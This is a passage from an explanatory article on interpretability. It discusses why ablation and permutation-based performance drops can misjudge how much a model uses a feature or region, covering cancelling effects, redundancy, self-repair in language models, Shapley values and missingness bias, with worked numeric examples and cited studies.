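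When the model is wrong, the second term can be large. Suppose a model multiplies x by 2, x has a variance of 1, and the outcome changes by s for each unit of x. The model effect of one standard deviation is always 2, but the rise in loss depends on s:

| True slope s | Loss rise, mean fill | Loss rise, permutation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (model is right) | 4 | 8 |
| 1 (model overestimates) | 0 | 4 |
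| 0 (x is irrelevant) | −4 | 0 |
| −2 (model has the wrong sign) | −12 | −8 |

This could be a single model in four hospitals. The model uses x the same way in each, but x predicts the outcome well in the first and is misleading in the last. Where the true slope is 1, mean fill makes x look irrelevant and permutation doesn't. Mean fill removes both the useful information in x and the model's overreaction to it, and the two effects on performance happen to cancel. Permutation also removes the information, but the model still overreacts to the random values.

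A negative drop therefore describes only these cases and this metric, and doesn't mean that the region lowers the output or that the model ignores it. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned a positive relationship where the real one is negative. They add that such models are usually suboptimal, because another model often performs at least as well without relying on the feature. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) interprets a negative drop after retraining without the feature as a sign that the feature adds noise. A fixed model, however, may be using a highly informative feature the wrong way round, as Kina and Petersen's classifier did with chest drains on X-rays where drains and disease conflicted.

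A positive drop can also combine gains and losses. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) reports an experiment that ablated six of a classifier's attention heads, the components that pass information between words in a transformer network. The classifier lost 257 correct positive answers and gained 50 correct negative ones, a net loss of 207, although at least 307 classifications changed.

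Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, avoid some of this cancellation by working image by image. They ablated each neuron in an image classifier and, for each image, averaged the changes in accuracy and loss. They then summed the absolute values of these impacts across images. By this measure, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only about 1.5% of its total impact. They call the result a causal effect, but it still depends on the labels. If a neuron makes the classifier more confident that an image shows a dog, its impact is positive for a photograph of a dog and negative for one of a cat.

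### Effects that cancel out

The average model effect can also be zero for an input whose ablation lowers performance. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The model's score is x₁ × x₂ and the true label is the sign of that product, so the model is always right. Changing x₁ from −1 to +1 raises the score by 2 when x₂ is +1 and lowers it by 2 when x₂ is −1. The average effect of x₁ is therefore zero, and its partial dependence plot is flat.

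But if x₁ is random, the product has the correct sign only half the time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Randomising x₂ instead has the same effect. Because the model needs both features, randomising both at once also lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the separate drops don't add up to the joint one.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, built a similar example with an outcome equal to

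**0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ (only if x₃ is at least 0) + noise**

Goldstein and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 cases with three features, each varying independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The slope of the outcome with respect to x₂ was −5 for half of the cases and +5 for the other half. The model's partial dependence plot for x₂ was nearly flat, but the curves for individual cases rose or fell steeply.

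If a model had learned this formula perfectly, x₁ would have an average slope of 0.2 and x₂ an average slope of 0, so x₁ would rank higher by average effect. Permuting x₁ would raise the squared loss by about 0.03, and permuting x₂ would raise it by about 16.7. The performance drop is 625 times larger for x₂, and here it is the better guide to how much the model uses each feature.

Fisher and colleagues derive a general formula for a feature with two values, such as whether a patient received a treatment. It applies to a model that has learned the true average outcome for every kind of patient. If treatment is unrelated to the patients' other characteristics, the formula becomes

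**rise in squared loss under permutation = 2 × Var(treatment) × (average effect² + variance of the effect across patients)**

The performance drop can be the same for a drug that helps everyone and a drug that harms half of the patients. Suppose half of the patients take the drug, so the variance of the treatment is ¼. If the drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by 10 points, the average effect squared is 100, the variance of the effect is 0, and the loss rises by 50. If it lowers blood pressure by 10 points in half of the patients and raises it by 10 in the rest, the average effect is 0, the variance of the effect is 100, and the loss also rises by 50. In both cases, these can be interpreted as effects of the drug only if no hidden factor influences both the treatment and the outcome.

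### Which effect to compare with which metric

A fair comparison uses the same fill for both measures and summarises the model effect in a way that suits the metric:

| Performance metric | Summary of the model effect |
|---|---|
| Squared loss or Brier score | Average squared change in output, case by case |
| Accuracy | Share of cases whose score crosses the cut-off |
| AUC | Share of sick–healthy pairs whose order changes |
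| Average score compared with the true rate of disease | Average change in output, with its sign |

For squared loss, the rise in loss equals the average squared change in the model's output if that output is the average target for every input. The model doesn't have to be additive. In the product example, randomising x₁ changes half of the outputs by 2 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average squared change and the rise in squared loss are both 2.

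Accuracy and AUC normally can't rise or fall by more than the share in the right-hand column. With the cut-off at 0.45, two of the four patients cross it, but the accuracy drop is zero because one prediction becomes wrong and the other becomes right. If the model was always right before the ablation, every crossing creates an error, and the drop equals the share.

The signed average is the right summary for finding out whether a region makes the model overestimate risk in general, but not for ranking regions by how much the model uses them, because opposite effects cancel. For the four patients, half of whom are sick, the average score falls from 0.625 to 0.325, so the model goes from overestimating the risk to underestimating it, a change the AUC does not measure.

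Fisher and colleagues mention a label-free alternative by Datta and colleagues (2016), which measures how much the predictions change when a feature is permuted, whether or not they become less accurate. This is closer to the model effect than any performance drop, but the researcher still has to choose how to average the changes. Suppose ablating one region changes the output by 1 in only 1% of cases, while ablating another changes every output by 0.05. The second region ranks higher by average absolute change (0.05 versus 0.01), but the first ranks higher by average squared change (0.01 versus 0.0025). The performance drop under squared loss will tend to match the ranking by average squared change, so a researcher who compares it with the average absolute change may find a disagreement that comes only from the averaging.

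## Why can removing a region the model uses leave performance unchanged?

Suppose a model reports a pneumothorax if it finds either a chest drain or the visible edge of a collapsed lung. On an X-ray that shows both, painting out just one of them doesn't change the model's answer, because the other is still there. A researcher who tested the regions one at a time would measure no drop in performance, and might conclude that the model uses neither.

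Redundancy of this sort can come from the data or from the model. Informational redundancy means that two regions carry the same information, so each can be inferred from the other. Functional redundancy means that the model's output changes little or not at all when one region is missing. Either kind can occur without the other. A drain and a lung edge are different pieces of evidence, but the model above needs only one of them. Another model might depend on both of two columns even though they hold identical numbers.

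### Duplicated information alone does not hide a region

Take three columns that always match, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an outcome equal to their shared value. One model averages the columns and another takes a majority vote. Both predict the outcome perfectly, but they respond differently when someone shuffles a column, which is a marginal fill:

| Columns shuffled | Rise in squared loss, average | Rise in squared loss, majority vote |
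|---|---|---|
| One | 0.056 | 0 |
| Two, moved together | 0.222 | 0.5 |
| All three, moved together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averaging model is additive. Each column has a coefficient of ⅓ and a variance of ¼, so the permutation formula from the previous section gives a rise of 2 × 1/9 × ¼, or 0.056. The other two columns hold the same information, but the averaging model cannot use them to correct the shuffled one, whereas in the voting model they outvote it.

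Spreading information over more columns makes the performance drop from shuffling any one of them smaller. With ten matching columns, shuffling one would raise the averaging model's loss by only 0.005. But changing one column would also move the output by only 0.1, so the small drop correctly reflects the column's small effect on the model's output.

A conditional fill would hide the column's importance in both models, because the matching columns reveal the removed value. Retraining without the column would also hide its importance, since the new model could rely on the matching columns.

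The metric can also add functional redundancy. With a cut-off of 0.5, the averaging model makes the same classifications as the majority vote, so shuffling one column does not reduce its accuracy.

Saturation has a similar effect. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds and then convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the log-odds start at −3, and a drain and a lung edge each add 6. The probability is 0.9999 with both, 0.953 with one and 0.047 with neither. Removing one region therefore lowers the probability by 0.047, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 6, so measuring log-odds instead of probability shows that the model uses both regions. This doesn't help with a majority vote, where the output doesn't change at all.

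### When either region suffices and when both are needed

Two small examples show how far removing one region at a time can mislead. Let each region be 1 when intact and 0 when removed, and let performance be 1 if the model gets the case right and 0 if it doesn't. The first model gets the case right if at least one of its two regions is intact, and the second only if both are.

| Test | Either suffices | Both needed |
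|---|---|---|
| Drop from removing region 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop from removing region 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the single drops | 0 | 2 |
| Drop from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Performance with only region 1 kept | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each region | ½ | ½ |

Single drops account for none of the joint drop when either region suffices, and for twice the joint drop when both are needed.

The model effect has the same limitation if it is measured on a single case. With the lung edge left in place, changing "drain" to "no drain" doesn't change the output, so the performance drop and the model effect are both zero. The drain affects the output only on X-rays without a visible lung edge. If these make up 40% of X-rays, setting the drain to present instead of absent changes the output in 40% of cases. A researcher can find this effect by averaging over varied cases, but not by removing drains only from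 images that show both signs.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone ablated a neural network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers inherited it by assuming a counterfactual theory of causation. In David Lewis's 1973 formalisation, event B depends causally on event A if B would have happened with A and would not have happened without A.

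In a standard counterexample, a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and shatter it. Either rock would have been enough, so the bottle still shatters if one is taken away. The test therefore implies that neither rock was a cause.

In a case of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it first, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Mueller expects ordinary ablation to identify the component that acts like Suzy's rock, but to miss the one that acts like Billy's until the first is removed. This holds only if the backup is imperfect. If Billy never misses, the bottle breaks even without Suzy's rock, so ablating one component at a time misses both.

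Most people would say that Suzy's rock broke the bottle and Billy's didn't, which suggests that a backup nobody needed is not a cause. But it can be impossible to tell from a model's outputs which region was the backup. Consider two programs:

- Program A looks for a drain and a lung edge, and returns "pneumothorax" if it finds at least one.
- Program B looks for a drain and returns "pneumothorax" if it finds one. Only if there is no drain does it look for a lung edge.

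On an X-ray with both signs, the lung edge is a joint cause of the answer in program A and an unused backup in program B. But the programs give the same answer for every possible X-ray, so no ablation of the input can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires examining their internal computation.

Whether the distinction matters depends on the purpose. The lung edge doesn't explain why program B flagged this patient. But in a hospital that takes X-rays before inserting drains, the lung edge is the only sign program B can use. *The Hydra Effect* raises the same problem for components inside a network, where the component responsible could be the one that normally performs the function or those that take over after an ablation. It suggests approaching the question with Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, but doesn't settle it.

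Mueller argues that missing a few causes can matter even when there are many candidates, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and ablation would miss those kinds systematically. Networks produce continuous outputs, but this doesn't help much because researchers usually choose a threshold and discard every component whose effect falls below it.

It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the output the same way, their contributions usually add up, so each one can be measured. The self-repair experiments described below provided better support for preemption.

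### Removing parts of brain recordings

In *Non-Invasive Neural Decoding in Source Reconstructed Brain Space*, Gideoni, Timms and Parker Jones (2024) trained networks to detect whether a person was hearing speech. The networks' input was estimated activity at points throughout the brain, calculated from magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The researchers then masked one anatomical region at a time, along with a border of neighbouring points.

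Masking a region never lowered accuracy by more than about 3%. But the unmasked networks were only about 66% to 68% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. If the 3% means percentage points, masking the region with the largest effect removed almost a fifth of the networks' accuracy above chance.

Gideoni and colleagues suggest that the relevant activity may be spread across the brain, or that the estimates may not separate the regions well enough. The second explanation is quite plausible because the method computes up to about 2,700 values as weighted sums of readings from roughly a tenth as many sensors, so the values must share much of their information. About a third of the points also belonged to no region in the atlas, so an important area might never have been masked. Masking several regions at once would have helped show whether the model could make up for the loss of one region by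 using others.

*Pretraining for Large-Scale Functional Connectome Fingerprinting Supports Generalization and Transfer Learning* (Ogg and Kitchell, 2026) describes an experiment that did remove regions together. Ogg and Kitchell trained networks to identify which of 4,987 people a brain scan came from. The input was a table of the correlations in activity between every pair of 100 brain areas. To ablate an area, they set its row and column to zero. They tested the networks on scans from days held out of training.

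Removing a single area usually made very little difference, so the researchers grouped the areas into 17 functional networks, such as those involved in attention, and ablated whole groups. They did this for two models, one using ordinary correlations and the other using partial correlations, which measure how two areas vary together after accounting for the other areas.

| | Partial correlations | Ordinary correlations |
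|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete input | 97.64% | 93.29% |
| Largest drop from one group | 0.87 points | 24.20 points |
| Drop from the top two groups together | Not given | 47.20 points |
| Drop from the top four groups together | 28.23 points | Not given |
| Drop from the top five groups together | 57.24 points | Not given |

For the partial-correlation model, the four most important groups had single drops of 0.87, 0.79, 0.73 and 0.68 points, which add up to 3.07 points, about a ninth of the joint drop. For the other model, the top two groups had single drops of 24.20 and 18.66 points, which add up to 42.86, close to the joint drop of 47.20. Data from the same people and brain areas therefore looked highly redundant in the partial-correlation model but hardly redundant in the other.

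Ogg and Kitchell conclude that the partial-correlation model learned a more widely distributed representation of identity. The comparison supports that, but other factors may contribute. Zero is probably more typical of partial correlations than of ordinary ones, so the ablation may have disturbed the ordinary-correlation model more. Removing four groups also deletes much of the input, about 40% of the table if the groups are of equal size. Accuracy measures only whether the right person ranks first, so that person's lead could have shrunk with each removal before any answers changed.

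### Self-repair in language models

The clearest evidence of backups comes from inside language models, where researchers can see how other components respond to an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* reported such an experiment in 2023 on a model with 7 billion parameters. The experiment used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, the experimenters replaced one layer's output with the output the same layer had produced for a different prompt.

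One study compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of the model's preferred answer. The direct effect holds the later layers fixed, while the total effect lets them respond, as an ordinary ablation does. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though losing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it and so make the total effect at least as large.

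Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

In a toy model with a complete backup, a component x normally passes on the input u, and the output is y = x + f. The backup f is 0 while x equals u, and becomes u otherwise. Setting x to 0 changes f to u, so the output is u either way. The component's total effect is zero, although it supplied the whole output in the intact model.

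Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backup components. But this model was trained without dropout, and it remained unclear why self-repair develops.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the test to individual attention heads, several model families and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the difference between the drop in the correct word's logit expected from the head's direct effect and the actual drop. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

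Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head. The average performance drop from removing a head can therefore combine cases of almost no repair with cases of too much.

Perhaps 30% of the repair didn't come from a backup component at all. Before producing its logits, a language model divides its combined activity by a measure of that activity's overall size. Removing a head tends to reduce the size, so the division magnifies whatever remains. In the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive, with S the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it,

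**change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect**

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% rescaling makes up for more than a third of the loss. For one head examined closely, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of words when the fill came from other text, and on every word when the fill was zero. So the amount of self-repair depends partly on the fill.

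These experiments remove internal components, which leaves the input intact for the rest of the model to use. When part of the input is deleted instead, the model can recover the missing information only from what is left. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this by corrupting sequences of numbers such as 2, 4, 6, 8, where the surrounding numbers reveal a missing one. Their small transformers could often still predict the next number, even though they were trained only on intact sequences.

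At first, one of these models kept at least 50% accuracy until about 40% of the numbers were corrupt. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it kept that accuracy until 90% were corrupt, with no measurable loss of accuracy on intact sequences. The extra training made the model better at using the sequences' informational redundancy, so a given ablation would reduce its accuracy less. The sequences themselves were equally predictable before and after.

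### Fifteen ablated features and a smaller margin

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, May 2026) shows why an unchanged answer after removing a feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Munigety tested GPT-2 small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Munigety decomposed the model's internal activity into features and found some that responded strongly when one particular name was the right answer.

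Ablating fifteen of these features together left the model correct on 98.4% of prompts, down from 100%. The average margin, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong one's, fell from 3.71 to 3.33. Ablating one feature lowered the margin by 0.67 on average for prompts where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The features affected the output, but the margin was usually too wide for the answer to change.

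Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task. This may well be right, but removing fifteen features is a weaker test than it seems. At least ten of them belonged to different names, so most were irrelevant to any one prompt. Together, the fifteen also accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activity that Munigety decomposed, so the rest of that activity could also have carried the name.

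### Removing several regions at once

Joint ablation is the most direct way to expose a backup, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of regions. The 17 groups of brain areas in the fingerprinting experiment form 136 pairs and 131,071 sets. The 100 individual areas form 4,950 pairs and more than 10³⁰ sets. Removing every set is practical only for very small networks or a few regions.

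Researchers can instead remove regions in order of the drop each causes when removed alone, starting with the largest, as Ogg and Kitchell did. This works less well when regions are fully redundant, because removing any one of them alone causes no drop, so they are removed last. Measuring the remaining regions again after each removal takes more computation, but it can reveal a redundant region once its backup is gone. However, if any one of ten regions is enough, performance stays the same until all ten are gone, and the measurements along the way don't show which to remove next.

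Mueller recommends also adding a region to inputs that lack it. Painting a drain into an X-ray that shows neither sign would reveal that programs A and B respond to drains, without a search for the right combination. This method finds regions that are sufficient by themselves, but it misses a column in the majority vote, which needs the support of another column.

Knowing in advance what the regions share can shorten the search. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes a small language model in which one unit distinguished words such as "the" from words with more content. Ablating that unit barely affected the model's predictions. Oskin then removed the distinction itself from the layer's output, whichever units carried it. This harmed the predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. For an X-ray, the equivalent would be to remove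 every sign of treatment together, rather than the drain, the dressing and the label one by one.

The comparison with a random direction is a matched control, which joint ablations need because they remove so much. In the same model, removing a certain type of unit from every layer raised the loss by 5.16, whereas the increases from removing it one layer at a time added up to only about 3.5. This gap is not strong evidence of redundancy, because removing an equal number of ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63, so most of the damage would have occurred whichever units were removed.

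### Shapley values over ablations

Shapley values avoid the choice of a particular combination by averaging over all of them. Applied to ablations, they divide up the model's performance instead of its output. If V is the performance with a given set of regions present, and the researcher restores the regions one at a time,

**Shapley value of a region = average over all orders of [V(regions already restored plus this one) − V(regions already restored)]**

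If either of two regions is enough, restoring the first adds 1 to performance and restoring the second adds 0. Each region comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. If the model needs both regions, restoring the first adds 0 and restoring the second adds 1, so each value is again ½. In both cases the Shapley values add up to 1, the drop from removing both regions. The drops from removing each region alone add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

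In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied Shapley values to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier whose filters detect patterns such as stripes. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. For individual classes, such as zebras, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values also did more damage than removing the filters that caused the largest drops when removed alone.

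The exact calculation covers every possible set of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values by removing filters in random orders. They stopped following an order once too many filters were missing for the network to work. They also used their remaining samples on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. In a smaller network, this second shortcut alone reduced the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000.

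Because a Shapley value is an average, a value of ½ doesn't show whether a region has a perfect substitute or is indispensable, and an engineer worried about a failing sensor would need to know which. Redundancy also lowers the values. If any one of ten regions is enough, each gets 0.1, and all ten rank below a region that contributes 0.2 by itself.

A region's contributions can even cancel out. A model might compare the two lungs and report a disease if they look different. For a healthy patient, it is right when both lungs are visible. Blacking out one lung causes a false alarm, but blacking out both makes them match again, so the model is right. If both start blacked out, restoring the first lung changes performance by −1 and restoring the second changes it by +1. Each lung's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is 0, even though removing either lung from the complete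 X-ray makes the model fail.

### Keeping only one region

A sufficiency test removes everything except one region and measures how well the model does. It needs only one ablation per region, and it distinguishes two cases that Shapley values treat alike. With only one region kept, performance is 1 if either region suffices and 0 if both are needed. If removing a region alone causes no drop but the model performs well with only that region, the model can probably use another region in its place.

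In a related test, Munigety ran GPT-2 small on a sentence with a different pair of names and copied in one attention head's output from the original sentence. One head restored 102% of the difference between the two sentences' results, and two others restored 32% and 11%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the model's performance. A fourth head scored −54%, a pattern Munigety associates with backup heads.

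A sufficiency test can also make a region look important when it played no part in the original output. Program B doesn't use the lung edge when it finds a drain, but it still reports a pneumothorax if only the lung edge remains. And a region that is useful only together with another, such as one lung in the model that compares two, may fail the test even though it is essential.

The larger problem is that almost the whole input is now fill. If a model gives the wrong answer for an X-ray that is black except for a drain, the black area may have caused the error, and the drain could still be sufficient.

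## Why can performance fall when nothing useful was removed?

An ablation that overwrites a region removes the region's information and also adds a fill that the model may react to. For example, an X-ray that is black except for a drain lacks nearly everything an ordinary X-ray shows, but it also has a large black area that no ordinary X-ray has.

Suppose that classifiers A and B each diagnose 90 of 100 brain scans correctly, and that blacking out one region lowers both to 70. Classifier A relied on signs of tumours in that region and now misses 20 tumours. Classifier B ignored whatever the region showed, but black pixels lower its tumour score, so the scores of 20 patients with tumours elsewhere in the brain fall below the cut-off. A researcher could distinguish the two classifiers with a matched control, by blacking out an equally large region without any signs of disease. Classifier B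 would again lose about 20 points and classifier A would lose none, provided that black pixels have much the same effect wherever they are.

### What training leaves open

Training fits a model to the inputs in its training set and puts few limits on its behaviour elsewhere. Take the two matching columns of 0s and 1s from the earlier example, and an outcome equal to their shared value. Consider the model

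**f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)**

The bracket is zero in every real row, so the model predicts perfectly whatever the value of c, and more data of the same kind would not help determine c. Shuffling x₂ removes no information the model needs, because x₁ still holds the same number. But the shuffled value differs from x₁ in half of the rows, and in those rows the output is wrong by c. The squared loss therefore rises by c²/2, which is 0 if c is 0, 0.5 if c is 1 and 50 if c is 10, even though all three models give identical outputs on every real row.

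The ablation itself creates this distribution shift, just as marginal averaging creates children with driving licences.

### Two correlated columns among ten

Hooker and Mentch's simulation, in which only linear models kept the correct order once two features were correlated, shows the problem in trained models. Each of the ten features varied uniformly between 0 and 1, and the outcome was their weighted sum plus a little noise:

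| Feature | x₁ to x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ | x₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Features x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, and the rest were independent. The first five features had the same coefficient, so they should have ranked equally, as they did in the linear models. The random forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, even though x₉ had a larger coefficient.

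In another test, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, which should have given them an average rank of 4 on a scale where 10 is the most important. More data eliminated the inflation when x₁ and x₂ were weakly correlated. When they were strongly correlated, the inflation shrank, but the average rank never fell below 5, even with 5,000 cases. This makes sense because nearly all the extra cases also have similar values of x₁ and x₂, so they reveal little about what happens when the two differ.

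### How an irrelevant column comes to look important

Hooker and Mentch explain the inflation with a smaller example. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, x₂ has no influence on it, and the two features again have a correlation of 0.9. On a plot of x₁ against x₂, the 200 training cases lie close to the diagonal. Shuffling x₂ scatters them over the whole square, including two corners that held almost no training cases.

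Each tree in a random forest divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each one. Almost no training cases lie near the corner where x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 0.1, so the rectangle covering that corner has to extend until it includes some. The right prediction at the corner is 0.9. If the rectangle extends upwards, it includes cases where both features are near 0.9, and the tree predicts about 0.9. If it extends sideways, it includes cases where both are near 0.1, and the tree predicts about 0.1. If half of the trees do each, the forest predicts about 0.5.

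When shuffling changes x₂ from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves x₁ at 0.9, the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which makes x₂ look important. The trees split on x₂ because it predicts the outcome nearly as well as x₁ does in the training data.

This explains how an irrelevant feature can look important, but in the ten-feature simulation, x₁ and x₂ both mattered and still looked more important than they were. Hooker and Mentch add that two correlated features produce a stronger combined signal than two independent ones. The forest therefore splits on them more often and underestimates their effects less at the ends of their ranges.

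Neural networks go wrong in a different way. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data like that in the smaller example, the networks' predictions varied much more away from the diagonal than near it. Squared loss penalizes errors in either direction, so erratic predictions raise the shuffled column's apparent importance.

A linear model has to extrapolate to the same corners. It continues a straight line, which gives the right answer here because the true relationship is also linear.

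### Larger than the cost of knowing nothing

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the test with ten features and found inflated values for x₁ and x₂ only in the random forests. Their neural networks gave nearly the same values as when all the features were independent. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because training doesn't determine how a network behaves far from the data. A difference in design or software may be enough to change that behaviour.

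Borgonovo and colleagues also define inflation more strictly. In this simulation, the permutation formula for linear models gives a rise in loss of about 0.167 for a feature with a coefficient of 1, however strongly that feature is correlated with another. They count only the information that the other features lack. By that standard, the correct value for x₁ is 0.033, and even the linear model's value is five times too high. I would keep 0.167 as the target for the model effect and 0.033 for unique information, which is the same choice as between marginal and conditional averaging.

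Their analysis of the Boston housing data is harder to dismiss as a matter of definition. The random forest was little affected, and the worst results came from a linear regression. The regression wasn't additive, because it included products of pairs of features, which can become very large for unusual combinations of values. Shuffling one column, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared loss by about 220. Always predicting the average price, without using any information about the areas, would give a loss of only about 84. Lost information therefore can't explain most of the rise, which must come from the model's response to the shuffled values.

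When Borgonovo and colleagues allowed only replacement values that were plausible given the other columns, the rise for zoning shrank from 220 to 0.72, and the rise for the crime rate shrank from about 95 to 0.65. Tax and access to highways became the most important features. With a different way of keeping the values plausible, the rise for zoning was still 54, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

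### Black squares and crossword puzzles

A photograph with black squares in it is the image equivalent of an impossible row. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) called the errors that such fills cause "missingness bias". They compared two image classifiers of similar size on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

Jain and colleagues removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from the inputs of two image models. The first, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and requires a complete grid of pixels, so they blacked the patches out. The second, ViT-S, is a vision transformer, which converts each patch into a separate item and processes the items as a set, so they could leave patches out altogether.

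| Test | ResNet-50, patches blacked out | ViT-S, patches dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with half of the image removed | Skewed towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton | Spread roughly evenly over the classes |
| Removing the least prominent patches first | Predictions changed quickly | Most predictions stayed the same |
| Changed predictions after removing a quarter of the image | Mostly unrelated to the original prediction | Usually related to it |

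ResNet-50 labelled a photograph covered in black squares "crossword puzzle", which suggests that it was classifying the squares. Filling the patches with average or random colours produced similar errors. Blurring the patches reduced the errors but left some of their original content visible.

The comparison changes both the type of network and the method of removal. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for ViT-S. This affected ViT-S much less than ResNet-50, but more than dropping the patches did, so both the type of network and the method of removal mattered.

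They also tested whether ablation could identify a good ranking of patches. They ranked the patches with LIME, which hides random sets of patches to estimate how much each one contributes to the output, then removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. ViT-S's own ranking changed its predictions fastest, but ResNet-50's own ranking did no better than a random one. The ResNet-50 result doesn't show whether the ranking or the test was at fault, since both relied on black patches. Training ResNet-50 with patches missing made its rankings distinguishable from random ones.

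Transformers can still fail when parts of an image are blacked out. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a transformer fine-tuned to detect brain tumours. On one scan, blacking out irrelevant patches changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across scans, blacking out patches skewed its answers towards "healthy" even when the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, were left visible.

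They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

**bias = sum over classes of (share after) × ln(share after / share before)**

If the share of scans classified as tumours falls from 50% to 20%, the bias is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. If the shares don't change, the bias is 0. The measure is imperfect because random ablation sometimes hides the tumour, which makes "healthy" a reasonable answer. It also misses errors that cancel out, such as one tumour scan changing to "healthy" while one healthy scan changes to "tumour".

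Sridhar and colleagues reduced the skew with a small linear correction to the model's outputs, without changing the model. The correction uses only the outputs for the ablated image, so it cannot restore information that the ablation removed. If it raises accuracy, part of the original performance drop came from how the model responded to the fill. Using a model designed to accept missing values doesn't necessarily prevent the skew. XGBoost, a widely used program based on decision trees, accepts blank entries, but leaving entries blank increased the skew on two of the three medical tables that Sridhar and colleagues tried.

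### Patches that look like disease

The fill that replaces a region can also look like evidence for a different class. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues, 2020) points out that covering part of a healthy brain also reduces the visible tissue. The altered scan may then look like a patient's. If the network classifies it as Alzheimer's disease, it has responded sensibly to the image, but the answer counts as an error if the researcher keeps the label "healthy".

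In *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018) moved a cube 40 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide through each brain scan and recorded how the network's output changed. The resulting maps differed somewhat between patients and healthy people. The researchers had already suspected a similar problem to the one above, speculating that the network mistook the cube for tissue loss, but they didn't test this. They had rescaled the scans so that 0 was the average brightness at each point, and they filled the cube with 0. If they filled it after rescaling, the cube would have looked more like a featureless average brain than a hole.

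If the explanation is right, the cube distorts the results for patients and healthy people in opposite directions. Suppose losing a region's evidence lowers the probability of the correct diagnosis by 0.10, and the cube's resemblance to tissue loss raises the probability of Alzheimer's disease by 0.08. The probability of the correct diagnosis then falls by 0.18 for a healthy person, because the two effects add up, but by only 0.02 for a patient, because they partly cancel. The region would look nine times as important in healthy people as in patients.

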